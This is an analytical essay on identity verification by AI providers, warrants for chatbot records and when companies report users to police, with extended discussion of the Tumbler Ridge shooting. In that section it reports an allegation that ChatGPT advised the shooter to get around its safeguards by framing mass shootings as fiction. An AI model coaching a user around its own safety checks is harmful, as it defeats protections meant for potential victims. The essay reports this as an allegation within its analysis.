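A consultant quoted by IT Brew compared OpenAI's check to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that cryptocurrency firms follow to prevent money laundering. Banks have followed such rules for much longer, with discouraging results.

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds in the EU between 2010 and 2014 and permanently confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated from a survey that compliance cost financial institutions worldwide about $206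 billion in 2023, a figure that covers far more than identity checks.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested the identity rules more directly in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They asked for shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money. International standards call for these firms to identify the owners, but 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A criminal can get around such a rule by finding one firm that doesn't follow it.

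These results don't show that KYC is useless. The amount confiscated is a poor measure of how much crime KYC prevents by stopping launderers from opening accounts. A verified name can also lead to a conviction even when the money is gone. The figures cover the whole system, including transaction monitoring, and nobody knows how much laundering there would be without that system.

US regulators themselves want better results. Under a rule proposed in 2026, they would expect banks' programmes to be effective and would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to the accounting firm BDO. AI companies that adopt KYC can therefore expect substantial costs, and there is little evidence from banking that it will prevent much misuse.

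### Leaks of identity documents

Unlike a password, a user's face can't be replaced after a leak. The most relevant breach for AI companies happened in 2025 at a customer support contractor for Discord. Discord said the attackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had submitted the IDs to appeal decisions about their age, much as flagged Claude users now submit documents to keep their accounts.

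Specialist verification firms have had security failures too. In 2024, 404 Media reported that administrator credentials for AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including Uber and TikTok, had been exposed online for more than a year. The credentials gave access to a system that contained links to people's identity documents. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy data on about 69,000 customers, including images of government IDs.

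The Next Web reports that roughly 2,500 of Persona's files were accessible at an internet address authorised for US government use. It is unclear how sensitive the files were, and the report does not establish that they included anyone's passport or selfie. Discord had chosen Persona for age checks in February 2026 but backed out after users objected, partly because the investor Peter Thiel's venture fund backs Persona. The fund has also invested in Anthropic. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Persona's chief operating officer as saying that Thiel has no role in the company's operations or decisions.

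Persona stores the ID images, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's own systems wouldn't find them. But a company that checks IDs for many clients is a more valuable target. Deleting the images as soon as the check is complete would remove most of the risk. A provider could keep just the verified name and the result, which is enough to answer a court order.

### People without acceptable documents

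The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Even in the United States, about 2.6 million adult citizens lack any government photo ID, according to a 2024 study from the University of Maryland. Other people have documents that would fail an identity check, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired IDs, temporary paper licences and digital driving licences.

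Refusing digital licences is unfortunate for privacy, because some can prove a single fact, such as that the holder is over 18, without revealing an address or licence number. They could also be a step towards anonymous credentials, which don't reveal the holder's name.

A valid passport may not be enough either. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) recounts complaints from Russian citizens living abroad. One, a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their account suspended immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. It has not confirmed why the accounts were suspended, so nationality may not have been the reason. Still, submitting a passport reveals a customer's nationality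 to a company that may not have known it, and the customer can't know beforehand whether it will count against them.

### Forged documents and borrowed faces

Verification firms publish counts of the forgeries they catch, but nobody has reliable figures for how many false documents get through. In 2024, a 404 Media reporter paid $15 to a website called OnlyFake for a realistic picture of a forged ID and used it to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder, because the forger also needs a matching face.

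That face can belong to someone paid to take the check. In 2022, the security firm CertiK investigated groups, mostly on the messaging service Telegram, that recruited people to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency companies. Some recruits would do it for as little as $8. Better forgery detection wouldn't help, because the document and the face are both genuine. The developer who wrote the forum post against OpenAI's check likewise argued that anyone determined to copy its models could pay others to verify.

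For tracing, a borrowed identity can be worse than a false one, because police who find an invented name know they need other evidence. If they find a real name, a passport and a matching selfie, they may search the home of someone who was only paid to pass the identity check. That person may be able to identify the buyer, but perhaps only by a Telegram username.

### The price of a false account

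Defenders of identity checks can argue that the checks make each false account more expensive, even if criminals still get around them. Evidence from weaker checks supports this. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index (2025) found that passing the text-message checks many websites require cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $0.10 with a British one. The researchers attribute such differences partly to how hard it is to get SIM cards in each country.

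The effect lasts only if companies keep up with the sellers' methods. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 Google accounts that had passed a phone check. Sellers had learned to use free internet phone numbers, and prices across the market fell by 30% to 40% until Google penalised the phone carriers that sellers used most.

Whether a higher price deters someone depends on how much they can earn before the provider closes the account. At $8 per account, a spammer who makes $1 from each would have to stop, while a fraudster who expects $500 from one victim would hardly be deterred. At that price, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has linked to efforts to copy its models would have cost $192,000, which a well-funded company could easily afford.

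OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person makes large-scale misuse harder, because each replacement account needs another willing person. Closing accounts quickly also makes misuse more expensive. An $8 account adds 0.4 cents to the cost of each scam message if it lasts for 2,000 messages, but 40 cents if the provider closes it after 20. Identity checks are therefore most likely to deter cheap, large-scale misuse, and only when the provider is also good at detecting it.

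## Court orders for chatbot records

A provider that stores prompts, payment details and verified names will eventually receive a court order for them. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's data became public in Maine in October 2025. Investigators had some prompts and wanted to know whose account they came from.

### The Maine warrant

Agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify a person who helped run at least 15 dark web forums, some of which carried child abuse material. According to heise's *Precedent*, the forums had at least 300,000 users and ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. An undercover agent eventually began talking to the administrator on one of the forums.

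The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Another involved a 200,000-word poem, and ChatGPT replied with an excerpt in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A.", which the administrator pasted into the chat, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. These exchanges were unrelated to abuse, but they were useful to the agents because they were so odd that probably only one account contained all of them.

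The agents quoted the prompts and answers in a sworn statement and obtained a warrant. According to Pfefferkorn, who cites the original report in Forbes, the warrant demanded the user's other conversations, the names and addresses associated with the account, and any payment data. OpenAI replied with an Excel spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Gizmodo reports instead that the government asked for no identifying information because it already believed it knew who the man was. Pfefferkorn's list is more specific and matches heise's, so Gizmodo is probably wrong about the request, though right that the agents had a suspect.

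Investigators had found him through what he said about himself in the forum chats, where he mentioned medical examinations, seven years of living in Germany and a father who had served in Afghanistan. In July and August 2025 he also told the undercover agent that he was too overweight for a military job. Recruiters told investigators that a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany had been over the weight limit at his first interview, in about June or July. The administrator later reported progress with his weight, and the recruiters confirmed that the 36-year-old now met the guidelines.

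heise's headline credits ChatGPT data with the identification, but its article explains that the agency did not need the data in the end. The prompts could still matter as proof. If the account that received the poem belongs to the suspect, that ties him to the administrator's forum name more tightly than his weight and his years in Germany do. Nobody outside the case can tell whether the spreadsheet showed this. Prosecutors charged the man with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material, and the charge remains an allegation.

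### Starting from an account or from a prompt

The FBI already knew whose account it wanted when it obtained a harassment suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. This kind of warrant works like one for a suspect's email. The police show a judge why they expect to find evidence in one person's records, and the company retrieves those records.

A reverse prompt warrant requires a provider to identify who typed a given prompt. Pfefferkorn classifies the Maine warrant as one, while *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) groups it with ordinary targeted warrants. Both descriptions are reasonable. The agents started from prompt text, but they were looking for one particular person and had good evidence that this person ran the forums. Pfefferkorn, who opposes broad reverse warrants, considers this one properly limited and a false match highly unlikely.

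The length of the answers was the main limit on how many users the order could identify. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so two people who type the same request rarely receive the same long reply. If the poem contained 50 places where the model chose between two equally likely words, there would be 2^50, or about 10^15, possible versions. Even if a million people had made the same request, the chance that any of them received the administrator's version would be about one in a billion. The main risk of error would come from people who had copied the poem and pasted it into their own chats.

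A search for a common prompt, by contrast, can return mostly innocent people. Suppose detectives investigating an arson think the culprit asked ChatGPT how to get the smell of petrol out of clothes. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 of them asked that question in the week of the fire, the search would return 8,000 accounts, nearly all belonging to people who had spilled petrol. Limiting the search to a city with one in 400 of the users would leave 20 accounts. At least 19 would belong to innocent people if the arsonist acted alone, and all 20 would if the arsonist never asked a chatbot. If the warrant also demanded each user's other conversations, as the Maine warrant did, police would receive the private chats of everyone on the list.

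Police have already done something similar with search engines. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* describes a Colorado investigation into a fatal arson, in which officers obtained a warrant for information on anyone who had searched for variations of the victim's address in the weeks before the fire. An address is a fairly distinctive search term, but Pfefferkorn points out that party guests, taxi drivers and pizza couriers look up addresses too.

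### What the Stored Communications Act covers

The main US law on these demands is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It is the basis for the distinction between account records, many of which police can get with a subpoena, and content, which usually requires a search warrant.

Congress wrote the Act when few people stored anything with an online service for long, and its warrant rule has gaps. Pell and Salgado (2026) explain in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, under some readings, police need no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. Year-old chats would then have less protection than new ones. A federal appeals court closed much of this gap for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). It held that people reasonably expect their stored emails to be private, and that the Act is unconstitutional where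 it lets the government read them without a warrant. Since then, large technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content.

Whether the Act covers chatbots at all is less obvious, since it protects "electronic communications" and a chatbot's user is not writing to another person. Pell and Salgado argue that it does cover them, because Congress knew that people would upload data for their own purposes, to store it or have a computer process it, and defined the term broadly enough to include a prompt. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds an argument from precedent. For more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as content. A prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query,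 and the model's reply is content for the same reason.

The government seems to agree, since the agent's statement in Maine cited the Act as the basis for the warrant. Pfefferkorn concedes that this is weak evidence, because the agent may have reused a template written for email. The FBI's decision to get a warrant for the Grok prompts also suggests that the government agrees, but that warrant is sealed and may rest on another law.

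In *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, Ohm (2026) argues that the Act probably doesn't allow reverse searches and that they also likely violate the Constitution. Ohm proposes that Congress ban them by default and then permit specific kinds, at first only requests to identify phones near a crime scene. Those requests would still require a serious crime, a showing that the search was necessary, and a cap on how many people the police could identify. Reverse prompt warrants would stay illegal unless Congress added them to the permitted kinds.

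To address the weaker protection of old content, Pell and Salgado would require a warrant for all content, notice to the user, and the exclusion of evidence police obtained in breach of the rules. This would help someone whose account police had already identified. It would do much less for the 20 people in the petrol example, because a single warrant could still name a prompt instead of a person.

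### What *Chatrie* settled

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant that rests on probable cause and describes what the police may look for. For decades, though, the third-party doctrine left many records unprotected. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers can't expect privacy in records they share with their bank, and in 1979 it applied the same logic to dialled telephone numbers. If typing a prompt into a company's system counted as sharing it with the company in the same way, the Amendment would not protect the prompt.

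The Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018, when it protected months of location records held by phone companies. On June 29, 2026, it went further in a case about a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The facts come from the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and witnesses and cameras established little more than that he seemed to be talking on a phone. Police obtained a warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The search had three steps:

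1. Google supplied anonymised data on every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after it.
2. Police shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the area.
3. Police shortened the list again, and Google named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left straight afterwards.

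The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to give Google his location and that two hours of data was too little to matter. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected both arguments. Even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting, and phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

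The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, the question that matters most for reverse prompt warrants. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority sent the questions of probable cause and particularity back to the lower courts. Those questions were still unresolved in mid-September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

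*Chatrie* doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning helps chatbot users. The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat log fits that description at least as well as a location record. Suarez and Mieczkowski caution that the ruling is still about location. A lawyer defending a chatbot user should therefore rely first on *Warshak*, which protects what people write, and use *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user gave up privacy in the text by sharing it with the company. Courts may be slow to accept even that argument. Pfefferkorn points out that many lower courts read the 2018 decision narrowly.

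The ruling leaves the rules for ordinary account records mostly unchanged, because the majority distinguished location data from telephone numbers and bank records. Police might therefore argue that a name is only an account record, so a subpoena is enough to find out who typed a prompt. This argument looks weak, because naming the person who typed a particular prompt also discloses what that person typed.

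If police do get a warrant, the dispute is over what counts as the search. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids, because Google has to look through every user's Location History (592 million people in October 2018) before it can name anyone. By this logic even the Maine warrant is questionable, since OpenAI would have had to search everybody's chats to find one poem. The opposing view is that a computer's query reveals nothing about the users who don't match, so the search covers only what the police receive. A warrant would then be acceptable for a distinctive prompt but not for a common one. This second view seems more sensible, and it fits the Supreme Court's description of the search as the moment when officers acquired Chatrie's data, although the Court was not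 deciding this point.

Free speech is another ground for challenging these orders. In the Colorado arson case, *People v. Seymour* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a warrant for search queries needs especially exacting review because searching for information is a form of expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this applies even more strongly to prompts, in which people often write out their reasoning for a paragraph or more.

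Courts may admit evidence against a defendant even after finding that the warrant was unconstitutional. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant "plainly" violated the Constitution but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The courts in *Smith* and *Seymour* did the same. Defendants have also had little success when police already knew which accounts were theirs. In June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, though he can still claim legal privilege over particular items. In another Manhattan case, a judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude.

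### OpenAI's rules for police

OpenAI's (2026) policy for American police and Microsoft's policy make the same distinction between account records and content. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions a subpoena, court order or warrant without specifically requiring a warrant for content.

OpenAI also requires each request to specify a time period and to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The second condition could block most broad reverse warrants. Two long, peculiar answers arguably identify one account unambiguously, but a question about petrol stains does not. However, OpenAI set this rule itself and could change it, or a judge could override it. Pfefferkorn also infers from the Maine case that if OpenAI can find the one account that received a certain answer, it can probably list every account that sent a certain prompt.

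Police who need time to get a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI tells users about a demand before disclosing their data, except in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency, or when the law forbids it. If a court orders secrecy, the user learns of the demand too late to contest it. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which serves customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, generally requires foreign police to go through the Irish authorities.

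### How many requests providers receive

The numbers are small but growing fast. The table combines OpenAI's half-yearly reports for 2024 and 2025, the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic's reports for both halves of 2025.

| Provider and period | Account records | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
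| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

OpenAI's total rose elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than its number of users. Even so, OpenAI disclosed data about only 392 accounts in the second half of 2025, or roughly one for every two million weekly users. It handed over data in response to 83% of the requests for content, 65% of those for account records and one of the ten emergency requests.

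The 22 requests to Anthropic concerned 63 accounts, and the company provided data in nine cases. If Anthropic had about 30 million users, it received 0.7 requests per million users, compared with 0.4 for OpenAI. The numbers are too small, and the estimate of Anthropic's users is too rough, to conclude that police are more interested in Claude.

These counts omit national security demands, which US law allows companies to publish only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the total for that period could be from 309 to 558. The reports also don't separate reverse warrants from ordinary ones. A demand for everyone who typed a common question would add one to the count of requests, however many people's chats it exposed.

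### How Google stopped holding the data

Google's experience suggests that police demand for a company's records can grow quickly once police know the company can supply them. Google received about 9,000 geofence requests in 2019, and by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Apple, whose phones are also widely used, reported receiving 36 geofence warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023. The Congressional Research Service attributes Google's central role largely to Sensorvault, its single enormous database of users' movements.

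In 2023 Google announced that it would keep Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and would cut the default storage period from 18 months to three. Once a phone's history has moved off those servers, Google has nothing to search when police ask which phones were near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn describes the change as the end of Google's ability to comply with geofence warrants. It did not end such warrants elsewhere, because other companies still store locations centrally, and the government was still seeking such data from Google in 2024. But by then the change had done more than the courts to limit these searches at Google, and it took effect without a ruling on whether the searches were lawful.

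An AI company could do something similar by storing chat histories only on customers' devices, or by encrypting them with keys that it doesn't hold. Its servers would still have to read each prompt to answer it, but they wouldn't need to keep a searchable copy. Police with a warrant for a known suspect's phone could still find the chats there, but the company would be unable to give them a list of everyone who had asked about petrol stains. The company would also lose the ability to search past chats for misuse, which is the reason Anthropic gives for keeping them.

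## When a company should report a user to the police

A company that scans its customers' chats for misuse may find someone who seems to be planning violence before the police know about it, and must then decide whether to tell them. US law requires online services to report child abuse imagery they discover, but for threats of violence, the Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, them to give the police a user's messages in an emergency.

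In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to the police. It closed her account but did not contact them. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

### From the flag to the second account

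In a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account (O'Leary, 2026). Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police, according to the letter. One lawsuit alleges that the system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). The detection system therefore worked, since it picked one troubling account out of hundreds of millions nearly eight months before the attack.

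The dispute is about OpenAI's review, in which about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police and management decided against it, according to The Decoder. Edelson, the law firm representing the victims, cites the Wall Street Journal in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as reporting that some of the employees wanted to alert the police.

The lawsuits go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. No court has decided which account is right.

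At the time, OpenAI referred users only if it saw a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that staff had not identified planning that met this threshold. Since the attack came so much later, they may well have been right that it wasn't imminent, but with hindsight they misjudged how dangerous she was. Requiring imminence is sensible before police force their way into someone's home, but not before a company passes on a warning, because it excludes the threats that police would have the most time to investigate.

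The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but didn't reduce the danger, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after the RCMP announced her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). This suggests that a search by name succeeded where automatic account linking had failed, though O'Leary doesn't explain why. Names alone would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because many customers share the same name.

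Court papers describe some of her exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). After an update in autumn 2025 and a series of cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

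OpenAI had closed the first account by then, so this exchange was presumably on the second. If so, ChatGPT was treating her messages as dangerous while OpenAI, it says, didn't know she was back. Repeated refusals could have prompted a human review even without a link to the banned account. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

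Police had dealt with the B.C. mass shooter several times before the attack, and she had been apprehended under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The best reason to think a referral might have helped is that officers could have read her chats alongside that history. But the earlier contacts hadn't prevented the attack, and nobody can know whether another warning would have.

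### Why most flagged users are innocent

In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have reported this account, but it is hard to find a rule that would catch it without sending police to a great many harmless people.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A filter catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 990 planners and about 100,000 innocent users, so the share of flagged users who are innocent is

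100,000 / (100,000 + 990) ≈ 99%

The filter rarely makes a mistake about any one person, but it examines about a million innocent people for every planner.

Human review greatly improves the result. Suppose trained staff read every flagged conversation, recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly judge 1% of the innocent users to be dangerous. The company could also raise the threshold and refer only users who have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date. Suppose 40% of the flagged planners have done so, and 0.05% of the flagged innocent users have written something that looks the same.

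| Who gets reported | Planners reported | Innocent users reported | Share innocent | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 990 | 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Those whom reviewers judge dangerous | 891 | 1,000 | 53% | 109 |
| Those who also meet the higher threshold | 396 | 50 | 11% | 604 |

Compared with review alone, the higher threshold spares 950 innocent people a report to the police but misses 495 more people planning violence, or about two innocent people spared for each planner missed. Many people who plan violence never carry it out, so this tradeoff may be better than it looks. If only one planner in 50 would go on to attack, the higher threshold spares almost 100 innocent people for each additional attacker it misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what police do with a report, since a careful conversation at the door harms an innocent person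 much less than an arrest.

A company could afford to review all the flagged chats. At ten minutes per conversation, this would take about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for ten people. The larger concern is the loss of privacy, because strangers would read some of the most personal things that 100,000 innocent people have written. If the filter ran every month and flagged different innocent people each time, it would expose more than a million of them in a year.

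The calculation also assumes that reviewers can correct the filter's mistakes. But a reviewer might make the same mistakes, such as taking a realistic scene from a crime novel for a real plan, or missing a real plan disguised as a novel.

### OpenAI's looser referral rules

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company can now refer users to the police even if they don't discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. The Next Web (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly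 insufficient".

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria several months before the letter, so the rules had apparently started to change before the shooting. A looser rule doesn't help with closed cases unless staff look at them again, and O'Leary's letter mentions no review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Such a review would intrude much less than scanning everyone, because staff have already read those conversations.

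OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure:

1. Software, including classifiers and reasoning models, flags a conversation or an account.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation under structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts if the case is difficult.
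4. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

The old wording is still in place, so whether a user is reported depends heavily on how loosely staff interpret "imminent". Unlike a ban, a police visit can't be reversed on appeal.

OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Since July, parents with linked accounts learn if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These steps reveal much less about a user than a referral does. However, a user whose chats keep ending may move to another chatbot, whose provider has no record of the earlier warning signs.

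### What referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments made 794 requests for information in the first half of the year. If they kept up that rate in the third quarter, OpenAI volunteered information about half as often as they requested it.

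OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer. It isn't clear from the public facts whether the referral saved a child or put an innocent man in jail.

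A Florida case provides better evidence that referrals can help. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman, who said he had been harassing her and that she had saved many of the messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record. Nobody can say whether he would have attacked her, but her evidence confirmed that he was a danger to her outside his chatbot conversations.

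In both cases, the available accounts indicate that police received what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer has objected to this, with good reason. A threat reads very differently if the chatbot had just asked the user to continue a story. In a case like this, the replies could help clear an innocent person, even though sending them means disclosing more of the conversation.

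Anthropic's known referrals mostly concern threats to the company itself. It has filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them over threats made in conversations with Claude, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Anthropic gave police identifying information about those five users, even when its own security staff doubted that a threat was credible. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for referrals. Anthropic may report a threat as any recipient may, but unlike an ordinary recipient, it holds the sender's account details and private chats. A published rule is especially important when the company deciding whether to disclose them is also the target.

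### The lawsuits and the therapist's duty to warn

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. Another 30 people who had been at the school sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued OpenAI later that month over the failure to notify the authorities.

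OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits. One of its arguments is that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company also denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. This second argument would matter to every AI company.

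That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

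The argument for extending this duty to AI companies is that an employee who has read a credible threat knows something the victim doesn't and can pass it on with little effort. The company also has the user's exact words, while a therapist may have only notes. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a reviewer at an AI company sees only a transcript written by a stranger.

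The therapists' rule would easily cover the Florida woman's case, because her former boyfriend had told ChatGPT whom he meant to kill. It might not cover a user who describes shooting people at an unnamed school, even though far more people could die.

How much the company knew also matters. OpenAI is also fighting a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have more trouble persuading a court of this in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had read some of the conversations and discussed calling the police.

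A duty to report every automated flag would be unworkable, as the example of 100,000 innocent users shows. A duty to report threats that a trained reviewer finds credible is much easier to defend. It would cover Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs have described the investigators' view accurately. But it would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, since they couldn't be liable for threats that nobody had read. The law would therefore also have to require a reasonable standard of review.

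Reporting can do serious harm when the reviewer is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that people write to ChatGPT about violence in fiction, in response to the news, or out of fear and anger. A new mother might tell a chatbot that she has frightening, unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby. Such thoughts are common and usually no sign of danger, but a police visit could lead to an investigation of her fitness as a parent. People who hear about it may stop confiding in chatbots, including some who would have benefited from a suggestion to see a doctor.

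There is some evidence that this can lead to more deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared US states before and after they adopted different versions of the therapists' rule, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or said less, and therapists may have avoided patients who seemed violent. This is a single study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result. People may also behave differently with chatbots. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

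A company has a strong case for reporting a user when a reviewer has found a credible threat, even if the user hasn't given a date. The case is much weaker when the reviewer can't tell whether the user is planning violence, writing fiction or asking for help. In those cases, a call from a mental health crisis team would often be better than a visit from armed officers.

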